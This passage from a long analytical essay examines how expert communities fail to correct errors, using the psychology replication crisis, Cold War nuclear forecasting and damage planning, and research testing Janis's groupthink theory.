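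She named no victims, so the scale of the problem is hard to judge, but Amy Cuddy was a clear case. Cuddy had become famous for a 2010 study of 42 people in which standing in an expansive pose raised testosterone and made people more willing to take risks. In 2015 a team led by Eva Ranehill tested 200 people and found neither effect, though the participants reported feeling more powerful. In 2017 Susan Dominus described in The New York Times Magazine how the criticism of Cuddy became personal and went on for years. Other researchers who had published equally weak studies attracted far less hostility.

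Fiske wanted critics to use peer-reviewed journals and private correspondence, but critics had already tried the journals. Meehl had even assured readers in a footnote that he was "not mad at anybody". Gelman replied to Fiske with a history that began with Meehl and described how slowly journals corrected errors that outsiders had pointed out. The new critics also brought new data, so their success doesn't show that rudeness worked better than politeness.

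Another complaint was that the replications were unfair. Simone Schnall had found that people judged wrongdoing less harshly when they had just washed their hands or been prompted to think about cleanliness. After a team failed to reproduce this for the 2014 special issue, she objected that so many of its participants had chosen the harshest ratings that there was little room for a difference to show. She also said she had no chance to review the finished paper.

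Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues made a similar case against the Open Science Collaboration in 2016. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Gilbert's group noted that replications succeeded about 60% of the time when the original authors had approved the plan beforehand, but only 15% of the time when they had not. But authors may also be less willing to approve a test when they doubt their own finding. A later project, Many Labs 5, helped to separate the two explanations. Researchers had experts revise the plans for ten of the disputed replications before collecting data, then ran them again with more people. The revised versions produced effects hardly larger than the first ones. Some replications were poorly designed, but this does not explain most of the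 failures.

### The results of 2026

A much larger project, SCORE, published its results in April 2026. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size.

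About half of the papers replicated (49.3%), including 49.0% of the 58 in psychology. The median effect in psychology, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.29 to 0.11. These papers covered much more than social psychology, so the apparent improvement on the 2015 figure of 36% may come from the different mix of studies. Rates by field ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but with so few papers in each field, the differences could easily be due to chance. There was no significant trend over the ten years.

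The replication rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed the data and found that one original study and one replication often don't provide enough information to tell whether the replication succeeded. When they pooled each pair, they could rule out an effect of zero in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases, depending on the method. Some of the methods allowed for the bias towards significant results. Their estimates of the effects were much closer to the replications than to the originals. Many of the original effects were probably real but much smaller than reported, as one would expect from studies with low power.

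*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, a response to the project that takes its title from the project's rate for individual claims, argues that nobody can call a rate low without first saying what rate would be acceptable. This objection is reasonable, since a field that tests only safe ideas would have a high rate and learn little. Tyner and colleagues themselves say that the best rate is unknown and that the real problem is overconfidence in published results. The record on overconfidence is poor, since 89.6% of the results in a sample of 200 of the papers were statistically significant, nearly sixty years after Sterling's count.

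### What the reforms have changed

Many psychologists now preregister their studies, publishing their plan of analysis before they collect data. Some journals also offer Registered Reports, in which editors accept or reject a study based on its plan and promise to publish accepted studies whatever the results, much as Walster had proposed. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers confirmed their first hypothesis, but only 44% of Registered Reports did. A gap that large is hard to explain by the fact that many of the Registered Reports were replications, or that researchers may have chosen the format for riskier ideas.

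However, a fixed requirement for larger samples can discourage research on groups that are hard to recruit. *Power to Detect What?*, which discusses how to choose a sample size in social and personality psychology, suggests that researchers studying a new question should plan to detect the smallest effect that would be worth using or studying.

It is harder to show that new findings have become more reliable. SCORE stopped at papers from 2018, when many of the reforms were still spreading. A 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, whose authors included Nosek and Nelson, reported that 86% of replications succeeded when laboratories followed the new practices from the start. Critics showed that the paper wrongly claimed all its analyses were preregistered, which broke one of the reformers' own rules. The journal retracted it in 2024, within about a year of the criticism.

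### Whether shared politics contributed

José Duarte and five colleagues argued in 2015 that social psychology had become too politically uniform. In one survey, only 6% of social and personality psychologists described themselves as conservative overall. Duarte and his colleagues thought this affected which questions researchers asked and how they described people who disagreed with them. One study, for instance, treated disagreement with environmentalist statements as "denial" of reality, although some of the statements expressed values. Duarte's group also argued, much as Oreskes does, that researchers look less hard for flaws in results they like.

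Low statistical power and selective publication explain the replication crisis without political bias. If political uniformity had caused the crisis by weakening criticism, fields with more political variety should have had fewer failures. Mitchell Langbert, Anthony Quain and Daniel Klein counted party registrations at 40 leading American universities in 2016 and found about 17 Democrats for every Republican in psychology and 4.5 in economics. Economics did no better than psychology in SCORE, though only 24 of the papers were from economics. In cancer biology, The New York Times reports, fewer than half of 50 experiments on animals and human cells held up. The findings that started the crisis, about sensing the future and expansive poses, had no obvious political slant.

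This comparison does not weaken the rest of Duarte's case. If a questionnaire treats a political opinion as a mistake, anyone who repeats the study with the same questionnaire will probably get the same result. Tyner and colleagues point out more generally that a replication can share the original study's faults and so confirm a finding that everyone is misinterpreting. Finding this kind of political bias would require examining the questions and the conclusions, preferably with help from people who do not share the researchers' politics.

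### Reform by insiders

Cohen and Meehl, who raised the objections, were psychologists, and so were Nosek and most of the others who pressed for reform after 2010. Narrow membership is therefore an unlikely explanation for the long delay, except that most of the journals' editors and reviewers had built their careers on small studies with positive results. They had little reason to declare that such studies were worth less than everyone thought.

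Closed criticism fits better, in the sense that objections appeared in print and went unanswered. The reformers got around this partly through venues that the established editors did not control. Ritchie's group published in *PLoS ONE*, Simmons and his colleagues started the blog Data Colada, and Nosek co-founded the Center for Open Science in 2013 with money from a private foundation. The internet also made it practical for hundreds of researchers to run a study together and post their data, which nobody could have done in 1962. Some of the delay may therefore have been due more to technology than to stubbornness.

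The experience of medical journals suggests that psychology's editors could still have acted sooner. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. This rule bound authors in a way that the advice of psychology's critics had not. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of the 30 large American heart trials they examined that were published before 2000 had reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become usual. Part of this drop may have come from treatments becoming harder to improve on.

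## Cold War nuclear strategists and secrecy

The civilians who developed American theories of nuclear war in the 1950s and 1960s could not check them by repeating experiments, as psychologists could, because no two countries had ever fought a nuclear war. They also did much of their work in secret, and most of it for the US Air Force. Critics have argued that these conditions made the strategists overconfident and out of touch with reality.

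Historians can now check two large American mistakes about nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies forecast that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 35 to 50 times as many long-range missiles ready to launch as it did. The officers who planned nuclear attacks left fire out of their damage predictions. Neither mistake began with the famous strategists, so blaming their community for both would be unfair.

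### The strategists and their methods

The strategists were based mainly at the RAND Corporation in California, which the Air Force set up after the Second World War as its civilian research arm. American Heritage describes a building with a guard in the lobby, a top-secret section in the library and a basement room for war games. Most of the analysts were men, and their isolation gave them a sense of mission and a good deal of self-confidence. Counting colleagues at universities and in government, they probably numbered no more than a few hundred. Many had trained in economics, mathematics or physics. They shared the tools of game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each side's best move depends on the other's, and systems analysis, which compares the costs and results of different ways of doing a job.

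Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, must from then on exist mainly to prevent them. In the early 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter led a RAND study of bomber bases, which found that a surprise attack could destroy many American bombers on the ground. He concluded that a country can deter an attack only with weapons that would survive one. Herman Kahn asked what to do if deterrence failed, and insisted in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that a war that killed 2 million Americans was very different from one that killed 160 million. Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two countries that each feared a surprise attack could stumble into a war neither wanted.

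Theories of deterrence are hard to test even in peacetime. Each year without a Soviet attack could mean that American weapons had deterred the Soviet Union or that it had never intended to attack.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and it soon launched the first satellites. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were building missiles much faster than they actually were. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by claiming in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, the agency's analysts accepted his claim in June.

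The official forecasts came from the CIA, the State Department and the armed services, whose intelligence staffs had to agree on a joint estimate or record their dissent in footnotes. The most important one, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, appeared in early 1960, and the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published its conclusions. Parkinson and Potter compare its forecasts of missiles on launchers with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

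| | Actual number | Joint forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Middle of 1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Middle of 1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Middle of 1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

When the agencies made this forecast, they had identified no launch sites outside the Soviet test range, so they reasoned from the tests. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and the analysts assumed the Soviets would deploy it widely. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but there had been only 15 by late August, so the agencies concluded that the programme was steady rather than a crash effort. They then estimated how many missiles one or two factories could produce and how many a Soviet planner would want. They calculated, for instance, that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in 1961 would make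 the Soviets very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases, but judged that Moscow would not pay for that many.

RAND did not produce the forecast, but this last step resembles the strategists' own way of predicting what an opponent will do from what a rational opponent ought to want. In fact, Soviet planners built only a few SS-6s and waited for a better missile because the SS-6 was enormous and could not stay fueled for long.

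The analysts had evidence against a large force. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, used what American contractors said about the work of deploying missiles to estimate that a force of 500 might need up to half a million construction workers. Nobody had seen construction on that scale. In the spring of 1960 a committee reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The U-2 spy plane had not photographed large parts of the country, so the missiles might have been there, but Parkinson and Potter think the absence of any other trace should have been much harder to dismiss.

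American secrecy made things worse. The Air Force had its own long list of suspected sites and at first did not share the evidence behind it with the other agencies. An Air Force colonel demanded the evidence on their behalf.

The next joint estimate, in August 1960, contained 36 dissenting footnotes. The Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 200 missiles in mid-1963, the director of the CIA expected 400, and the Air Force expected 700. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissents suited each service's short-term interests. The Air Force would get many of the new American missiles and bombers, so a high estimate helped its case for money, while the Army and Navy were competing with it for the same budget. But self-interest does not explain why the Army and Navy, which benefited from a low estimate, had still forecast about 140 missiles for 1961. All the agencies had assumed that the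 Soviets would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers and disagreed only about how many.

New evidence settled the question of the missile gap. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, which ended the flights. That August an American Corona satellite returned its first usable film, and in December another photographed an ICBM site. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. By that summer, satellites had found several sites still under construction. The September 1961 estimate, which the Office of the Historian has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, lowered the figure for the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

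The Air Force dissented again and put the figure at about 50. One of its four reasons was that Soviet foreign policy was aggressive, which "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". The Air Force thus treated Khrushchev's bluffs as evidence of real capability.

The scare had sources besides the forecasts. John F. Kennedy and other senators who wanted more defence spending had promoted the idea of a gap, and the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintains that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Soviet successes in space would have alarmed Americans whatever it had estimated.

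### Why planners counted blast but not fire

A nuclear explosion knocks buildings down with its blast wave and sets them alight with its heat. If enough fires start at once, they can merge into a firestorm with hurricane-force winds, as happened at Hiroshima. Yet throughout the Cold War, American planners calculated only the damage from blast. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, tried to explain why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

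*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) collects declassified documents that bear on Eden's argument. It summarises her example of a bomb about 20 times as powerful as Hiroshima's exploding above the Pentagon. The blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down nearby buildings, while fire would destroy nearly everything across a much larger area of 40 to 65 square miles. Eden's "very conservative" estimate is that fire doubles the damage from a modern weapon. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body that studied weapons effects, put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage, which would make the burnt area 4 to 25 times as large as the blast area.

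Eden blames an "organizational frame", an organisation's settled way of defining and solving its problems. The Air Force's frame came from the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. By the early 1950s its intelligence analysts were giving each type of target a vulnerability number based on how well it could withstand blast. A planner could work out the likely damage from that number, the size of the bomb and how far from the target it would explode.

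The system predicted blast damage well, and tests in the Nevada desert improved its predictions. But the testers did not want fire to confuse their measurements, so before a well-known test in 1953 they made a house highly fire-resistant to see what blast alone would do to it. Each test therefore taught the planners more about blast but little about fire. Fire still seemed too unpredictable to include in the system, so they saw no reason to study it.

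Several people with access to the secrets objected. In 1952 Brodie and two RAND colleagues, Charles Hitch and Ernst Plesset, warned that a five-megaton bomb would cause a firestorm up to four miles from the explosion, and briefings on their study went as high as President Truman. In 1957 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission described a Pentagon study which found that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all the weapons' effects. He wrote that the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy.

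The objections became more urgent in 1960, when a joint staff under the Air force general who commanded the nuclear bombers drew up the first national plan for nuclear war. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that the plan ignored firestorms and demanded so much destruction that the ruined facilities of Hiroshima would not have met its standard. President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and his defence secretary, Thomas Gates, also criticised the plan for counting only blast, but the administration was about to leave office. In June 1961 the planning staff concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur", citing Nagasaki as a city that had not had one, though Eden thinks it did.

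The physicist Harold Brode reopened the question of predicting fire damage in the late 1970s. With money from the Defense Nuclear Agency, he and his colleagues developed a method that they considered about as reliable as the one for blast. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, stopped the research. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden, meaning that it only added to damage he was already sure of.

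Colley's attitude is reasonable for a planner who has to guarantee that a target will be destroyed, especially a buried missile silo, where fire would add little. But it is a poor basis for deciding how many weapons to buy or whether to use them. Leaving out fire made each weapon look weaker than it was, so the planners asked for more weapons. It also understated how many civilians would die.

*Whole World on Fire*, a hostile review of Eden's book in Physics Today, suggests that newcomers to a field sometimes "discover" what its specialists already know. It also accuses Eden and the physicist Theodore Postol, who worked with her on part of the book, of blaming a conspiracy for the omission of fire from the war plan. Burr's documents support the first point by showing that Brodie, Burke and Kistiakowsky all knew about firestorms. But Eden's explanation depends on habit and does not require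 a conspiracy, and specialists who knew about fire still did not get it into the plan.

### What outsiders said

Critics including the political scientist Philip Green attacked the strategists' claim to be scientific. In *Deadly Logic* (1966), Green argued that their technical language concealed political and moral choices. In his essay "Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence", he gave the example of the American decision to build a force that could strike first, on the assumption that the Soviets could not match it. The Soviets did match it, and by the early 1970s they had more ICBMs than the United States.

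Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, was harder to dismiss as an outsider because he was an expert on game theory. One of the field's best-known problems, the prisoner's dilemma, shows why he distrusted the strategists' use of game theory. In one version, two countries must each decide whether to arm. Each is better off armed, whatever the other does, but if both act on that reasoning, both end up worse off than if neither had armed. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Rapoport also objected that the strategists had no sound way to choose the numbers in their calculations, such as the probability of a nuclear war. Neither he nor Green persuaded the government to give up deterrence.

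To observe nuclear strategists directly, the social scientist Carol Cohn attended a summer course on nuclear weapons in 1984, as one of ten women among 48 college teachers, and then spent a year at a university centre for defence studies. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes how she liked many of the men she met and wanted to know how they could discuss nuclear war so calmly. She thought part of the answer was their language. They called dead civilians "collateral damage" and bombs with less fallout "clean".

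When Carol Cohn first questioned nuclear strategists in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to their jargon, they talked to her at length, but she could no longer say what she wanted. Their closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which meant a balance of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist. She found she could go for days without thinking of the people the weapons would kill.

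Cohn concluded that the theory was about weapons and not people. Her example is a proposal to limit each missile to one warhead. If it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, and each side has 1,000 missiles, an attacker who fires them all destroys 500 and has none left. According to the proposal, the aggressor would end up worse off than its victim. If each missile carried ten warheads, the attacker could destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800, so strategists said that such missiles made war more tempting. Neither calculation includes the damage to the country attacked.

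This example is less damaging than it appears. The sentence about the aggressor came from a magazine article by the columnist Charles Krauthammer, not from a strategist's study. The calculation is also a sensible way to assess whether a nervous government might think it had to fire first. Cohn's stronger point is that the men regarded other questions, such as whether the weapons protected anyone, as important but outside their field. In Longino's example, mainstream economists dismissed their feminist critics in much the same way.

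Cohn observed one centre for a year without a comparison group, and she did not show that its language had led to a false prediction. Her article still became famous. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists* (2023) complains that people often cite it but have done little of the further analysis it called for. Larkin's *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited* (2025) considers how Cohn's article applies today.

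In December 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a study in *Science* which found that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the northern hemisphere, an effect they called nuclear winter. Some of them had studied dust storms on Mars. They examined the consequences of fire, which the war planners had left out. More detailed models soon predicted milder cooling, and scientists still disagree about how severe it would be. In 1985 the Defense Department accepted that the effect was possible, but argued that this strengthened the case for its existing policies.

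### The case for the strategists

The strategists disagreed with one another. Brodie's group wrote in 1952 that a large nuclear exchange against cities would be "national suicide" for both sides, whereas Kahn thought that with shelters and preparation the United States could survive a war and recover. Schelling wanted the two governments to agree to limit their weapons, but other strategists thought such agreements dangerous. But Cohn noticed that even rival arms control proposals often shared assumptions, for instance that the two countries would always be enemies.

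Some of the strategists' ideas seem to have made the world safer. A government that is sure some of its missiles will survive an attack, because they are on submarines or in strong silos, does not have to fire at the first alarm. Many historians credit Wohlstetter with showing why this mattered, and Schelling with helping persuade officials that they could negotiate with an enemy about weapons.

The historian Bruce Kuklick doubts that the strategists had much effect on decisions. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), he argues that their theories more often justified what governments had already chosen to do. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, he thinks RAND's influence declined between 1946 and 1961 and that Eisenhower had little use for its ideas. Mahnken, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes a similar gap between theory and practice in Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The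 Revolution that Failed*, a history of the later nuclear competition.

If Kuklick is right, the strategists don't deserve much of the blame for the size of the arsenal or much of the credit for submarines and treaties. The 1960 war plan fits his view, because the military staff who wrote it ignored the warning about fire that Brodie and his colleagues had given eight years earlier. RAND still bears some blame, since Burr notes that its later work tended to reinforce the habit of counting only blast damage.

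### Separating secrecy, patronage and narrow membership

The missile gap is a good test because the agencies cut their forecasts within about a year of the first satellite photographs, without changing their members or budgets. The main cause of their shared error was therefore missing data, mostly due to Soviet secrecy, which no American reform could have removed. The agencies could still have been more doubtful about their forecasts before the photographs arrived.

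Secrecy also kept outside scientists from criticizing the estimates of fire damage. The evidence from Hiroshima was public, but the war plans were not, so a physicist outside the government could not have known that planners were ignoring fire. The planners had to answer only critics with security clearances, and the most senior of those, Eisenhower and Gates, left office before they could change the plan.

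The armed services' intelligence staffs had much the same information but worked for different employers, so their estimates offer some evidence about patronage. In June 1961 the Army and Navy thought the Soviets had only "a few" ICBMs on launchers, while the Air Force thought they had at least 120. The Army and Navy were close to the truth. Rivalry between patrons led to a better answer than the Air Force would have reached alone, and also to Burke's criticism of the war plan. RAND depended on the Air Force far more than the CIA did, yet RAND analysts warned about firestorms in 1952. It is harder to know which subjects they avoided for fear of displeasing the Air Force.

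Narrow membership is a poor explanation for the omission of fire, since most of the people who objected to the omission were insiders. Cohn's account also does not suggest that including more women would have changed the field much by itself. She found that women learned to talk and think like strategists just as men did, and she noticed herself doing the same. Different training may have mattered more, as it did when planetary scientists asked where the smoke would go.

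The error in the missile forecasts was also easier to discover than the error in the damage predictions. The forecasts were for particular dates, and after 1960 analysts could count the launchers in satellite photographs. Only a nuclear war could have tested the damage predictions directly, and the planners were still leaving out fire more than thirty years after Burke complained about the omission.

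## Groupthink theory and its tests

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale University, introduced the theory of groupthink in 1971 to explain how small groups of capable officials made disastrous decisions. Three of the four disasters he first studied were Cold War decisions that a president made with a small circle of advisers. Writers now also apply the term to whole scientific fields, usually to suggest that researchers agree because they want to agree. If the theory is sound, it explains how criticism can stop even when no one forbids it.

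### Janis's model

Janis set out the theory in a 1972 book and revised it in 1982. In the revised version, groupthink develops in five steps:

1. Conditions. The group is cohesive, meaning that its members value belonging to it. Janis thought groupthink needed cohesion but that cohesion alone would not cause it. The danger grows if the organisation has structural faults: the group is isolated, its leader pushes a favoured option, it has no methodical procedure, or its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. It also grows under stress, when the group faces an outside threat, sees little hope of a better plan than the leader's, and has lost confidence through recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.
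2. Striving for agreement, which overrides realistic judgment.
3. Symptoms. Janis listed eight. Members believe that the group cannot fail and that it is morally right. They explain away warnings and hold a crude view of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, think everyone else agrees and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.
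4. Poor decision-making. The group considers too few options and aims, neglects the risks of its favourite and never returns to the options it rejected. It gathers little information, uses it selectively and makes no contingency plan.
5. A bad outcome, which is likely but not certain.

The last four symptoms are forms of closed criticism or help to produce it. Two of the structural faults, isolation and similarity among members, resemble narrow membership. Janis therefore proposed that narrow membership helps to close off criticism, a link that the earlier episodes suggest but do not establish.

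### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles armed and trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. *Groupthink*, an early draft of Janis's argument, opens with the question President Kennedy asked afterwards, "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis did not think stupidity was the answer, because some of the most talented men in American government had taken part in the decision.

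The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, opposed the plan in writing but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for keeping quiet. The president's brother Robert had told him to stop pressing his objections because the president had made up his mind. Janis regarded Schlesinger's silence as self-censorship and Robert Kennedy's advice as mindguarding.

The White House gave other reasons for the failure, including political miscalculation and secrecy so strict that it excluded experts, according to E-International Relations' *‘Groupthink’ and US Foreign Policy*. Such secrecy would have kept critics out regardless of how the advisers felt about one another.

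Declassified documents that Janis had not seen also weakened his reading. In 1998 Roderick Kramer used them to re-examine the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, summarises the result as evidence of politics and not necessarily of groupthink. A president worried about looking weak, for example, may choose a bad plan even after hearing good objections to it.

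Clark McCauley had raised a related doubt in 1989, using Janis's own descriptions. He concluded that some advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions had gone along in public without being convinced. Janis seemed to think that members of such groups come to share the group's beliefs. Historians can hope to find private doubts only where advisers went along unconvinced.

### Experiments with students

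Most experimenters have put students in groups of three to six and given them a problem to solve in 20 to 40 minutes. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave 40 groups the case of a school in crisis. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers, and she trained some leaders to invite ideas and others to press for their own. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, as Janis would have expected, but friendship among members made no difference. Carrie Leana found much the same about leaders in a 1985 study of 52 groups. But in her study the strangers withheld more information than students who had worked together for 15 weeks, the opposite of what Janis predicted.

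These students had little at stake. To make failure more personal, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, an article from 1992, told some groups that a camera was filming them and that teachers would show the worst discussions in training classes. They made some groups cohesive by giving them a name to wear and having them list what they had in common, while the other groups listed their differences. The 180 students, in groups of three, then had to help an assembly line whose slowest worker was holding everyone up. Raters scored each solution from 1 to 7, with these average results:

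| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups under threat did badly, which Turner and her colleagues considered the first experimental evidence that Janis's conditions lead to poor decisions. But groups that were neither cohesive nor under threat did just as badly, and they should have done best if each condition made groupthink worse.

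The symptoms did not fit the theory either. They were not concentrated in the cohesive groups under threat, and members of cohesive groups said they felt more comfortable raising objections. With an average of only 15 groups in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real effect on the symptoms. The greater comfort with raising objections is harder to attribute to the small sample because it is the opposite of what the theory predicts, although people caught up in groupthink might not notice that they were censoring themselves.

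In a later experiment with 123 students, Turner and colleagues made all the groups cohesive and gave some of the threatened groups an excuse for doing badly by playing background music and telling them it would probably spoil their performance. These groups produced better solutions than threatened groups without an excuse. The researchers concluded that members under threat try to protect the group's good image. Unlike Janis's theory, this explains why an excuse would help.

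In 2000 Won-Woo Park ran the most complete experimental test of Janis's model, giving 64 groups of four students a role-playing exercise and testing 23 of the model's predictions. Aldag (2022) reports in *Groupthink* that only two received significant support, while seven results were significant in the opposite direction. If the model's variables were unrelated, about one of the 23 results would be expected to be significant by chance. Park therefore seems to have found real relationships, most of which contradicted the theory. He concluded that Janis's predictions were "only partially correct". The exercise had no real consequences for the students, so the results may not apply well to groups under serious stress.

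### Coded historical cases

Researchers cannot experiment on a president's advisers, so some have tried to study past decisions more systematically. McCauley compared eight decisions, six with groupthink and two without. All eight groups were cohesive and under outside threat, so neither condition could explain the difference. The best predictors were isolation, a leader who promoted his own view, and similarity among members. The last finding gives some support for blaming narrow membership, but it rests on eight decisions.

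Esser's 1998 review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes a more ambitious study that Philip Tetlock and four colleagues published in 1992. They used historians' accounts of ten decisions to rate how well a standard set of statements described each group, a method called a Q-sort. They then compared the ratings with ideal profiles of groupthink and careful decision-making. Their results matched Janis's verdict on all seven of the cases he had analysed. Of the three others he had suggested as likely examples of groupthink, the British cabinet's appeasement of Hitler fitted, but two American rescue missions did not. One aimed to free the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and the other to free the hostages in Iran.

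The seven matches support the theory less than they seem to, because Janis had built most of it from those same cases. The other three cases were a test on new material, and only one of them fitted the theory.

Tetlock's group also estimated the strength of each link in the model. Structural and procedural faults strongly predicted striving for agreement, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which predicted poor decision-making. Cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to striving for agreement. Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow later studied 33 international decisions, using several sources and experts' assessments, and Rose lists their results as further support for the view that structural faults matter.

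In 1987 Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth tested the last step of the model on 19 international crises. The more signs of poor decision-making they found in a crisis, the worse it turned out for the United States. This is the least surprising part of the theory, since almost any account of group decisions would predict it.

All these studies are vulnerable to hindsight. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, cite evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer that the group worked badly. The ratings were based on accounts by historians who knew how the Bay of Pigs ended. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer faced a similar problem when they coded 88 statements from the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They found twice as many statements supporting groupthink as contradicting it, but an accident report concentrates on what went wrong. They acknowledged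 that without a comparison group they could not rule out other theories of poor decision-making.

### Which parts survive

The finding that has held up best is that groups with directive leaders show more groupthink. In *Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001), groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Groups of people inclined to conform did not show more groupthink than other groups. Aldag and Fuller point out, however, that the finding about leaders is true almost by definition, because a leader who discourages other options will hear fewer of them. Early experiments on leadership also did not show that such leaders made the final decision worse. Methodical procedures have some support as well.

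Research has not supported cohesion as the main cause of groupthink. In 1994, Brian Mullen and his colleagues combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Esser notes some evidence in their data that cohesion harms decisions when a group is large and its cohesion comes from personal liking. Researchers have also disagreed about what cohesion is. In Bertram Raven's analysis of Watergate, Nixon's aides did not much like one another, but they all badly wanted to belong to his inner circle.

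There is also no good evidence that the symptoms of groupthink occur together, as they should if one process causes them all. Turner's group found mostly low correlations between them, but poor measurement may partly explain this. One commercial questionnaire, which asks five questions about each of the eight symptoms, is too unreliable to show whether they occur together. Among 284 people who answered it, the reliability of the eight scales ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 would mean that the questions on a symptom were perfectly consistent.

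Reviewers largely agree about these results but not about what to do with the theory. Park found in a 1990 review that researchers usually tested only part of the model and got partial support. Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested the whole model, and none whose results had all supported it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. Esser thought it was too early to keep or discard the theory and valued it for the ideas it had prompted, but in 2022 Aldag thought it survived because of faith and hindsight.

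Aldag's case against Janis's full causal chain is stronger than the case for it, but some of Janis's advice does not depend on that chain. A leader can hold back his own opinion and invite outside experts whether or not cohesion causes groupthink. Researchers have rarely tested that advice directly, and Rose thinks testing it should be a priority.

### Diagnosing groupthink from one or two symptoms

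In 1989 Janis wrote that finding a few of the eight symptoms of groupthink was not enough. An investigator should check whether "practically all the symptoms were manifested", and whether the conditions for groupthink and the signs of poor decision-making were also present. He had been more lenient in 1982, when he allowed that a few very pronounced symptoms might cause all the damage. Esser also defends some flexibility, because one symptom is a crude view of an enemy, and some groups have no enemy.

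One or two symptoms are not enough to diagnose groupthink. Suppose each of the eight symptoms appears in 30% of healthy groups, independently of the others. The chance that a healthy group shows none of them is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. So about 94% of healthy groups would show at least one symptom and 74% at least two, but only about 0.1% would show seven or eight. The 30% is an assumption, but with any similar figure, a critic who requires only one or two symptoms would find groupthink in most healthy groups.

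Analysts who count symptoms can also disagree about the same event. One team found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the *Challenger* decision, while Esser found five. Mark Maier looked at two symptoms and concluded that the decision was not groupthink.

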